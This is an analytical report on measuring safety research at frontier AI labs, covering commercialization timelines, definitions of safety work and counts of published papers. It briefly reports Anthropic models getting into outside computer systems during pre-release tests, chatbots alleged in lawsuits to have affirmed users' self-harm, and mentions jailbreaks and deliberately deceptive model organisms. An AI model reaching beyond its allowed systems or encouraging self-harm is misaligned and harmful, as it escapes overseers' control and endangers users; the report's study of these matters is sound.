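# Did safety research at frontier AI labs grow or shrink after commercialization? The measures and their limits

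## What changed at the labs, and what could "grew" or "shrank" mean?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models. All three began mainly as research organizations and now sell products built on their models or supply the models to a parent company that does. They also do safety research, which is intended to prevent harm from AI systems. People who argue about whether that research grew or shrank as the labs commercialized usually cite figures such as papers published, people employed or computing power set aside.

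Commercialization, a lab's move to selling products and answering to investors or to a parent company's product plans, happened in steps over more than a decade. "Grew" also has several meanings, so safety research at one lab can have grown in one sense and shrunk in another over the same years.

### How each lab became commercial

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founding announcement described its aims as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish (OpenAI, 2015). The donors committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The cost of compute, the computing power used to train, run and study models, proved that expectation wrong. Many of OpenAI's corporate rivals belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and did not have to pay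 market rates for server time (Fortune, 2019). Elon Musk, the biggest initial donor, also reduced his commitment in early 2018.

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into OpenAI LP, a new "capped-profit" company that could take money from investors. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control. OpenAI (2019) said the new company had around 100 people working on capabilities, safety and policy. It also said that day-to-day work was not changing and that the focus was on new technology, "not commercial products". TechCrunch was more skeptical, writing that readers would now be much more justified in "attributing a profit motive" to OpenAI's papers. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

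OpenAI released its first commercial product in June 2020, fifteen months after the capped-profit announcement. It was an API (application programming interface) that let other companies' software send text to OpenAI's models and get text back. OpenAI opened it to a limited group of customers (OpenAI, 2020). By September, it had drawn tens of thousands of applications, and Microsoft had licensed the underlying model, GPT-3, for use in its own products (OpenAI, 2020). ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought the company a mass audience, came out in November 2022. Within four months, Shopify, Snap and Quizlet were building it into their services (Fortune, 2023).

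In October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalization, which changed its ownership structure and made the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Microsoft received a 27% stake, and the deal lifted old limits on raising capital (Fortune, 2025). Accounts differ on whether the nonprofit kept control. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) treated the nonprofit's remaining 26% stake as a surrender of 74% of its control. But Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*, stated that the nonprofit still controls the business. Taylor's account is safer on the legal point, because the right to a share of the profits is separate from the power to choose directors, but it doesn't establish how much the nonprofit restrains the business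 in practice. In June 2026 OpenAI took the first formal step toward selling shares to the public, without settling on a date, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026).

DeepMind's founders started it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. For the next nine years it had a single wealthy owner and did mostly research, some of which went into Google's products. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, the company's other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models that Google sells. The merger also changed which people and papers belong to "DeepMind" in any later count.

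Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, so it never had a nonprofit stage. The founders included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, its former vice president of safety and policy (Contrary Research). *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents the choice of a public benefit corporation as the first step in a design meant to commit the company to safety while letting investors profit. The 2021 certificate of incorporation already included the purpose to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic began selling its first products, the Claude models, in March 2023.

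Commercial pressure at Anthropic then rose steeply with no change in legal form. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, against about $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). The company submitted a confidential draft of its listing papers on June 1, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and filed them publicly on October 26. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a special class of stock that separates control from ownership. The stock has no claim on profits, but it lets a trust of financially disinterested people elect a majority of the board.

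### Where to draw the line

A before-and-after comparison needs a date, and each lab offers several. What sits in the "before" period changes a good deal with the choice.

| Lab | Possible dividing date | What the "before" period then contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | March 2019, capped-profit company | Only the nonprofit years |
| OpenAI | June 2020, paid API | Also 15 months under a structure built for investors, with no product |
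| OpenAI | November 2022, ChatGPT | Also more than two years of API business |
| OpenAI | October 2025, recapitalization | Also nearly three years of ChatGPT |
| DeepMind | January 2014, purchase by Google | A little over three years as a start-up |
| DeepMind | April 2023, merger | Also nine years as part of Google |
| Anthropic | 2021, founding | Nothing |
| Anthropic | March 2023, first Claude models | About two years of research on investors' money |

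The best date depends on which part of commercialization is suspected of harming safety research. Someone who suspects investors should divide OpenAI's history at 2019, while someone who suspects product deadlines has more reason to choose 2020 or 2022. The early dates leave very little earlier work for comparison, since the labs were small and safety research was a young subject. The late dates would understate the effect of commercialization, in either direction, because much of the commercial change had already happened.

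A researcher who left OpenAI in 2021 for the newly founded Anthropic counts as a loss at one lab and a gain at the other, even if the total amount of safety research stayed the same. A fall in safety research at OpenAI around that time is therefore weak evidence that commercialization reduced safety research overall, though it could still be evidence about OpenAI.

### Level, share, and keeping up with the models

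Growth most simply means a rise in the level of safety research, which is the absolute amount, measured in papers, people or compute. It can also mean a rise in the safety share, which is safety research divided by a stated total, such as all papers or all staff. The level can rise while the share falls. For example, if a lab grows from 300 staff to 4,500 over some years, and its safety team grows from 30 to 90, the team has tripled but its share of staff has fallen from 10% to 2%.

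Both descriptions are accurate, so a press office could choose one and a critic the other. The level matters to someone who wants to know how much work is being done on a problem. The share is closer to a measure of priorities, but only if it is calculated from a sensible total. Suppose that 200 of the invented lab's original 300 staff were researchers, and that 900 of the later 4,500 are. The rest sell, support and run the products. Safety's share of the research staff then falls from 15% to 10%, which is proportionally much smaller than the fall from 10% to 2% of all staff. Most of that larger fall came from hiring people such as salespeople and support engineers, whose jobs don't include safety research.

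In the same example, the answer also depends on the starting date. Say the lab had 100 staff in an earlier period, before it took any investors, and 4 of them worked on safety. The share of staff working on safety then goes from 4% to 10% to 2%. An analyst who compares the early period with the middle one finds that the share rose after the investors arrived, while one who starts from the middle period finds that it fell sharply. Over the whole span the share halved, but the number of safety researchers rose more than twentyfold. These figures are made up, but they are plausible for a company growing this fast.

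A third sense is the amount of safety work relative to the capability of the models, which is arguably the sense that matters most for the danger itself. A more capable model can do more kinds of harm, so a team of constant size may be falling behind. If the earlier model in the invented case had three abilities dangerous enough to need study, its 30 safety researchers came to ten for each ability. If the later model has 18, its 90 researchers come to five for each, half as many as before, even though the team has tripled.

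The arithmetic is easy because the example gives the number of dangers. Real labs have no agreed unit for capability, and the need for safety work may not grow in proportion to it. A testing method developed for one model may work on the next with few changes, so the lab would need fewer people per danger. Or a new ability may bring a kind of failure that the old methods miss, and then even a growing team could be too small. This is therefore the hardest of the three to measure, and it can't be inferred from a rise in the level or the share.

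### Inputs, outputs and effects

People, compute and money are inputs to safety research. Its outputs are papers and tools, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a test that a lab runs before release. The research has an effect if it makes the models that a lab releases less likely to do harm. The public mostly cares about effects, but the data it has is mostly on inputs and outputs, and is rather patchy. Any countable measure of research effort is a proxy, and it can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to that effort.

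Commercialization can move safety effort out of publications and into operations without reducing it. To limit misuse of its first product, an API, OpenAI required a review of each application before it went live, cut off customers whose uses caused harm, and listed content filters and active monitoring among the ways to make a use safer. This work required staff and plausibly made the product less harmful, but a count of papers would miss nearly all of it. Whether it is research depends on the definition. OpenAI also gave a small number of outside academics access for research on misuse, and their papers might depend entirely on OpenAI's model but have no OpenAI author.

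Outputs can also fall for a good reason. In tests before release, four of Anthropic's models got into outside computer systems because a faulty setup had left the test environment connected to the internet. The company then suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations, as Radar Digital reported from the listing papers. A count of completed evaluations would show a drop in safety work that month, even though the company stopped them out of caution. According to the same papers, Anthropic had delayed the training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. No count of papers or staff would show that sacrifice.

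Inputs have the opposite weakness, because they can rise without producing results. A lab could employ ninety researchers on problems that never affect a released model, while a method that three people work out in a month could change every model it ships. An increase in staff or compute shows more effort, but it takes further evidence to show that products became safer.

### Why people expect opposite results

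People who expect commercialization to help safety research argue that revenue pays for researchers and compute, that labs with strong models can study failures that weaker models never show, and that paying customers want reliable systems. OpenAI made the funding argument in 2020, when it explained why it was offering its models through a paid API instead of open-sourcing them. The first reason it gave was that the income helped fund its work on AI research, safety and policy.

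People who expect commercialization to hurt safety research think that launch deadlines crowd out slow work, that companies keep results from their competitors, and that product and safety teams want the same compute. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, holds a version of this view about OpenAI. In a passage that Gioino quotes, he wrote that the company is "making its profits a higher priority than the safety of its products".

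OpenAI had an obvious interest in its argument, which it made while announcing the product it was selling. It also listed safety with the rest of its AI research, so readers can't tell how much of the money would go to safety. Ebrahim's evidence is mainly about wording. In its tax filing for 2024, OpenAI described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, "benefits all of humanity". In the filing for the previous year, it used the phrase "safely benefits humanity".

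The wording is a poor guide to when OpenAI changed, though. In the filings as Gioino reproduces them, OpenAI still described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in 2023, four years after it created a company to give investors a financial return. The word "safely" appears only from 2022, although earlier versions spoke of "safe AI technology". The founding announcement also exists in two versions. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted on the day of the announcement for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, reproduces it with AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's site omits "safely".

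Anthropic's S-1, the filing for its stock market listing, raises a similar difficulty. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), writing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it would sound as much like a normal business as possible. If he is right, seeking public investors changed how Anthropic talks about safety, and this could have happened without Anthropic reassigning any researchers.

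The two expectations also conflict less than they seem to. The argument from revenue is about the level, because more money should let a lab hire more safety researchers than it otherwise could. Ebrahim's complaint is about priorities, which is closer to the share. Both sides could claim to have been right about the invented lab with 90 safety researchers among 4,500 staff.

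## What counts as safety research?

The figure of 90 safety researchers at the invented lab depends on who counts as one. Someone who trains a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a weapon probably does. A colleague who uses the same training method to improve the chatbot's summaries is harder to classify. A lab that sells chatbots needs a lot of this second kind of work, so counting it as safety research can turn a measured fall into a rise.

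### How a safety method became a product method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a rule that awards points, and the system learns to collect as many as it can. For a task such as scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write a good rule. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had people watch pairs of clips of a system's behavior, each a second or two long, and pick the better one.

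A second network, now usually called a reward model, learned to predict those choices by giving each clip a score. If the two clips score A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)), so a clip that scores one point higher has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. The system then trained to earn high scores while people kept comparing new clips. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

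Both labs presented the work as safety research, at a time when neither had a chatbot to sell. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) argues that people should not have to write goals by hand, because a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behavior. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) introduces the work with a reference to the company's technical AI safety team.

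Five years later, OpenAI's Alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, which the company was already selling. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors wrote some of the prompts themselves, and customers had submitted the others to OpenAI's API. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, now usually a customer's, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

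The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarizing, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it did not significantly reduce bias. Fortune (2022) described the model as progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The model was also a better product, because one that makes up less is safer to rely on and gives customers more reason to pay for it.

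OpenAI later described RLHF as its "main technique for aligning our deployed language models" in *OpenAI's alignment plans*. How much RLHF contributed to sales is disputed. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) thought it was not very important to the companies' revenue at that point. A commenter on the post replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT affected AI research about as much as $10 billion of investment would. Christiano answered that the conversational format and easy access mattered more, and that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually.

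The commenter later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved much worse in public and had perhaps been trained without RLHF. This is weak evidence, because an outsider was guessing how Bing was trained. But if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano's reply suggests, counting later papers on it is a poor way to measure how much a lab cares about safety.

There is still an argument for counting papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as safety research. According to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, Christiano regarded the method as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. To study where human feedback fails, researchers need systems that use it. This argument applies to papers on how people could supervise an AI system whose work they can't check, but mostly not to papers on getting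 higher customer ratings.

### What the boundary does to a count

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 relevant papers published by the three labs from January 2022 to July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was on better uses of human feedback. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's reasoning from its internal numbers, accounts for 24% of all 80 papers, but 39% of the 49 that remain if that group is excluded. Excluding all 31 would be too strict, though, because the group includes research such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Delaney and colleagues considered debate too undeveloped to help with current products.

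The boundary can also reverse a trend. Both labs in this table are invented.

| Invented lab | Safety papers including RLHF | Safety papers without RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishes more and more on RLHF | 10, then 16 | 6, then 4 |
| Stops publishing on RLHF once it is routine | 12, then 9 | 4, then 8 |

Depending on which column is used, the first lab's record improves by 60% or worsens by a third, and the second lab's falls by a quarter or doubles.

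Safety research that works tends to end up in products, as RLHF did. A definition that stops counting a method once it becomes a standard part of products will show a decline at any lab whose safety research succeeds. Counting everything that descends from a safety paper, however, would overstate safety research by including much of the routine work of training a chatbot. Delaney and colleagues saw "no clear boundary" between safety research and research on making models more capable.

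### Product safety and forward-looking research

One way to divide safety research is by how soon it is supposed to help. In a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked labs to describe their technical safety teams and to distinguish "immediate product safety" from "forward-looking/fundamental research". Its examples of product safety were RLHF, safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests or answers) and the prevention of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). Its examples of forward-looking research were mechanistic interpretability and model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave so that they can test whether safety methods work on them.

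RLHF, which OpenAI and DeepMind had introduced as a step toward safe AI in general, was by now the institute's first example of product safety. The labs' answers also show how hard the distinction is to apply. OpenAI listed subteams and projects, including interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic listed teams that ranged from interpretability to safeguards. Neither sorted its list into the two kinds, but Z.ai, a Chinese company, placed its safety center under immediate product safety. Some work belongs to both kinds. A test for dangerous capabilities can determine whether a model goes on sale next month, and researchers can also use it to learn about the models they'll be training in two years.

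### When a safety score measures capability

Another criterion is whether an improvement in safety is more than a by-product of better models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applies this criterion to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

The researchers collected models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They reduced these to one capability score per model using the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most across models. Among 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark results. They then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings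 are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
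| Chatbot Arena | wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists attempts to get around its restrictions | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | does not just repeat the answer the user favors | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Several of the safety tests therefore correlate with general capability about as strongly as the capability tests correlate with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated strongly with capability, and that a lab could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model.

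These results don't match the institute's division between product and forward-looking work. Jailbreak resistance is product safety, yet the more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at it. Researchers use GPQA to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do, which seems forward-looking, but it behaves like an ordinary capability test. An analyst who kept only forward-looking research to exclude capability work labeled as safety would discard some of the work that is easiest to distinguish from capability work.

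The study is about tests, however, and doesn't show that half of all safety papers are worthless. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. The correlation across models does little to undermine that result, because Ouyang and colleagues compared models that had the same architecture but different training. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can control for capability this way, but they found that later work tends to drop such controls. Their remark about "safety by association" may matter more for counting safety papers. They argue that people label research as safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. A count that identifies safety papers by their authors' team will have the same flaw.

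Later studies have mostly supported the central finding, but they make individual correlations look less reliable. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, were exceptions. The pattern held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, so it isn't limited to the models available to Ren and colleagues.

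Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, a test of social bias. One of its questions describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may name the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy scores correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. That accuracy score is often the only bias score companies report when they release a model.

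Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that how closely a safety benchmark tracks general capability can depend on how it is scored. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether they were unsafe. Its correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 71% when the score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 16% when it covered only the safe ones. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests among seven models also disappeared with 18. Ren and colleagues used more than 18 models, but their individual figures still need a fairly wide margin of error.

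The negative correlations also mean that a lab's safety scores could get worse while its safety research grows. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because it can help design a weapon. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that more capable agents can be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave. Companies nonetheless often present safety scores as signs of safety progress when they release models, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026).

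### A broad count and a narrow one

The main argument for a broad definition is that harm to today's users matters too. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on current harms as well as catastrophic risks, and its report describes a growing number of lawsuits claiming that chatbots from OpenAI, Google and others encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. A filter that recognizes a suicidal user and changes the conversation could save a life, whether a safety researcher or the legal department asked for it. A broad count is also more likely to include effort that moves from long-term research to product safeguards.

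The case for a narrow definition is that safety research a company would not do for profit is better evidence of its priorities. A company that sells a chatbot to banks has to stop it from insulting their customers, even if its managers care nothing about safety. Delaney and colleagues list reputation, regulation and more useful products as commercial reasons for safety research. Work that pays for itself in these ways should grow with sales, so its growth can't show whether commercialization changed a lab's priorities.

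Very little published work passes that test. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies' incentives to grow much in three areas with few or no papers: model organisms, risks from interactions between AI systems, and systems that are safe by design. Together these areas account for 3 of the 80 papers. Depending on the definition, the same collection contains 80, 49 or 3 safety papers, and 3 are too few to show a trend. The incentives can also change. For instance, if regulators required companies to explain their models' decisions, companies would need interpretability research to comply. A strictly narrow count would also favor research that no customer wants, some of which may not protect anyone.

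The broad definition is better for measuring how much work goes into preventing harm, and the narrow one for testing whether commercial pressure pushed other work aside. Anyone who reports a trend should choose at least two definitions before looking at the numbers, apply each to every year, and publish all the results. One workable pair is all research meant to prevent harm, and the same research without product safeguards and routine RLHF, with papers classified by topic, not by team. If both counts rise, safety research grew under either definition. If the broad count rises while the narrow one falls, the lab did more work on product safety but less longer-term research, and reporting only that safety research grew would omit that decline.

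## How many safety papers have the labs published?

The published counts of the labs' safety papers use different definitions of safety research, cover different years, and have different rules for papers with authors from several institutions. Partly for these reasons, Anthropic comes first among the three labs in one count and last in another.

### Yearly counts since 2023

The clearest yearly figures come from the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The institute counted research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from people who misuse AI or from AI systems that don't do what their developers intend. The count includes work on mechanistic interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a trained model. It excludes papers on hallucinations (false statements that chatbots make up)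 and model cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model.

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| All three | 22 | 34 | 38 | 20 | 114 |

The three labs' combined output rose by 73% from 2023 to 2025, and Anthropic accounts for 13 of the 16 additional papers. From 2024 to 2025, the other two labs' combined total fell from 23 to 18, while Anthropic's nearly doubled. The institute did not count the labs' other papers, so the table doesn't show what share of their published research was about safety.

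Numbers this small can change a lot by chance. If a lab's underlying rate of publishing stayed the same, so that each paper was equally likely to fall in 2023 or 2025, a split at least as uneven as Google DeepMind's 13 and 9 would happen about half the time. Its apparent decline is therefore very weak evidence of a real one. The chance is only about 2% for Anthropic's 7 and 20, and about 5% for the combined 22 and 38. These percentages probably make the growth look more certain than it is, because one project can produce several papers at once.

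If the labs kept up their pace from the first five months of 2026, they would publish 48 safety papers that year (20 × 12/5), with about 19 from Anthropic, 17 from Google DeepMind and 12 from OpenAI. This projection is very uncertain because it is based on only 20 papers. The 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate runs from about 29 to 74, so the true rate could be lower than in 2025 or almost twice as high. Papers also don't arrive evenly through the year, since researchers often finish them for conference deadlines.

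The person choosing the papers also changed partway through. Zach Stein-Perlman, who evaluated AI companies' safety practices in a project called AI Lab Watch, collected the papers up to July 2025, and the institute's staff collected the later ones. Stein-Perlman was deliberately selective and focused on extreme risks, but he acknowledged that his choices were not entirely consistent. If the staff were slightly less selective than he was, the count for late 2025 and 2026 would rise without any change at the labs, while a stricter standard could hide real growth.

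The previous edition of the index, published in December 2025, gives some idea of how stable the count is. In it, the Future of Life Institute counted 34 papers from Anthropic, 19 from OpenAI and 30 from Google DeepMind between the start of 2023 and November 8, 2025. In the July 2026 edition, the totals for 2023 to 2025 are 38, 23 and 33. If all 11 additional papers came out in the last seven and a half weeks of 2025, the labs published at more than twice their earlier weekly rate. They may have done so, or the institute's staff may have added older papers they had missed. The order of the labs is still the same in both editions, and no lab's total changed by more than four papers.

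The staff could directly test how much the change of coder matters by classifying the 2024 papers again without seeing Stein-Perlman's choices. If the two lists were nearly the same, the change would matter much less.

### How collecting the papers changes the total

Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024, or 2.6 a month. The institute's figures for 2023 and 2024 average 2.3 a month, which is surprisingly close given that the two collections use different definitions. Delaney and colleagues counted technical research that helps developers build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They excluded research on correcting problems in systems already on the market and on preventing model theft.

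To find papers, they read through the posts on the three labs' websites and wrote a program to search arXiv, the preprint server where researchers post many machine-learning papers. The program looked for certain safety-related terms in the title and a first author who worked at one of the labs. They then reviewed the results by hand.

An error in the code made the first version of the study leave out relevant papers. Correcting it raised the total from 61 to 80, an increase of almost a third, which is much larger than the 12% rise from 2024 to 2025 in the institute's combined count. Searching for title terms can distort a trend even when the code works, because researchers' vocabulary changes. A list of terms that suits papers from 2024 may miss more of the older ones.

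For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected far more papers. Their set has 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from the three labs, Meta, Microsoft and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, with the help of an OpenAI model. Their definition includes policy research and work on products already in use, so it could cover a paper on bias in a hiring tool, which the institute would probably exclude because it focuses on extreme risks.

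Most of these papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research publications, but it contained none from Anthropic. Strauss and colleagues therefore took Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' websites and counted research blog posts as well as papers. They did not do the same for Google DeepMind, so a short research post could add to Anthropic's total but not to Google DeepMind's.

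The two studies also define "Google DeepMind" differently. Delaney and colleagues counted DeepMind but not Google Brain for the months before the two merged in April 2023. Strauss and colleagues combined everything from Google and DeepMind for the whole period, so their count covers a much larger pool of researchers, including Google employees who never worked for DeepMind or Google Brain.

The collections are not fully independent. Stein-Perlman drew partly on Delaney and colleagues' list of papers, and the institute then extended Stein-Perlman's collection. Strauss and colleagues also used the Delaney list to find papers on company websites. A paper missing from the Delaney list could easily be missing from the others, and the similar monthly rates may partly come from this shared material. Agreement among the collections is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three teams had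 each started from scratch.

### Safety papers as a share of all papers

The figures from Strauss and colleagues allow a comparison between companies and universities, but the denominators are ambiguous. The study lists 383 safety papers from companies and 795 from universities. It also lists 2,157 company papers and 6,104 university papers under "All Generative AI", a label that would normally include safety papers. But those two larger counts total 8,261, while the whole collection has 9,439 papers. The difference is 1,178, exactly the number of safety papers, which suggests that the larger counts exclude them.

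The label therefore seems wrong, and the larger numbers seem to cover only non-safety papers. If so, the shares are as follows.

| Group | Safety papers | Other generative AI papers | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five companies | 383 | 2,157 | 15% |
| Six universities | 795 | 6,104 | 12% |

Dividing 383 by 2,157 instead would give the companies a share of 18%, which is too high. Strauss and colleagues adjusted for how many of each paper's authors worked at each institution and reported shares of 16% and 12%, which fit the corrected calculation well.

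Companies devoted a somewhat larger share of their published generative AI research to safety than universities did. This comparison pools more than five years of papers, so it doesn't measure whether that share rose or fell. It is also little help in judging OpenAI or Anthropic, because the companies' combined share depends mainly on Google DeepMind. After the adjustment for authorship, Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the companies' 1,527 generative AI papers, OpenAI for 64 and Anthropic for 62.

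Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, estimated how the share of each lab's publications that were about safety changed over time. Finke used 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index, which starts in 2023. One of Google's Gemini models estimated from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then counted each item as either safety or not, and used regression to fit a curve to each lab's safety share over time.

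The estimated share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke called the decline at Anthropic "very robust" and thought the company's reputation for safety came mostly from its output around 2023. But Finke also offered a more innocent explanation, that the people who build products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had begun to publish more. That would lower Anthropic's share even if its safety researchers were as productive as ever.

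A more serious objection to the Anthropic result is that Finke's program read only the company's main research page, while Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment blog. The count therefore misses more than a dozen posts, including the results of a joint safety evaluation with OpenAI. Many of the missing posts are recent, so the omission lowers the end of Anthropic's line more than the beginning.

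Suppose a lab puts 10 safety posts among 20 on its main site in one year, and 12 among 40 a few years later. Its safety share appears to fall from 50% to 30%. But if it also published 20 safety posts on a separate blog in the later year, the true share is 32 out of 60, or 53%, which is no decline. Finke accepted that a second version of the analysis should add the alignment blog. Until someone does that, the falling share at Anthropic is little more than a reason to look further.

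The figures for the other two labs have problems as well. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years come to about six a year, so a few posts can change its trend. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers its safety share compared with a lab that works almost entirely on language models. A title may also not show what a post is about. OpenAI's 2017 post on the origins of RLHF, for example, is titled "Learning from human preferences", with no mention of safety.

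### Who gets credit for a co-written paper

Many safety papers have authors from several institutions, so a count needs a rule for dividing the credit. The choice of rule alone can change both the totals and the ranking of labs. In a hypothetical paper with eight authors, the first author and four others work at a university, two work at Lab A, and one works at Lab B.

| Rule | University | Lab A | Lab B |
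| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First author: the whole paper goes to the first author's institution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any author: every institution with an author gets a whole paper | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional: each institution gets its share of the authors | 5/8 | 2/8 | 1/8 |

In machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work, so first-author counting is a fair guide to who led a project. But it gives no credit for a colleague's supervision or for access to a model that outsiders couldn't otherwise study. Any-author counting includes those contributions in full, but it can count the same paper for several labs, so the labs' totals can't simply be added together. Fractional counting avoids this double counting, but it gives the eighth author as much credit as the first.

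Delaney and colleagues assigned arXiv papers to labs by first author, but included any research published on a lab's own website. Stein-Perlman mostly left out collaborations with outside researchers, which he described as a weakness of his list. Strauss and colleagues used fractional counting for most of their results, which reduced their sample by around two-fifths. They gave each author only one institution, choosing one of the eleven in their study whenever possible. A professor who also worked part-time at Google could therefore count entirely for the university or entirely for Google.

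A 2026 count of safety papers at three major machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, ranks the labs very differently from the institute's table. Under the any-author rule, Google DeepMind has 107 papers since 2019, OpenAI has 74 and Anthropic has 51. In the institute's table, Anthropic is first and OpenAI is last. When the conference papers are credited only to the organization that led the work, Google DeepMind's total falls to 42, and MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, comes first with 48.

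The authorship rule explains only part of the reversal. The conference count starts two years before Anthropic existed and leaves out anything a lab published only on its own website. It also includes more work on making models resist attacks, and a language model classified its papers using only their titles and abstracts. Still, the drop from 107 to 42 at Google DeepMind comes from the rule alone, since both figures are based on the same set of papers.

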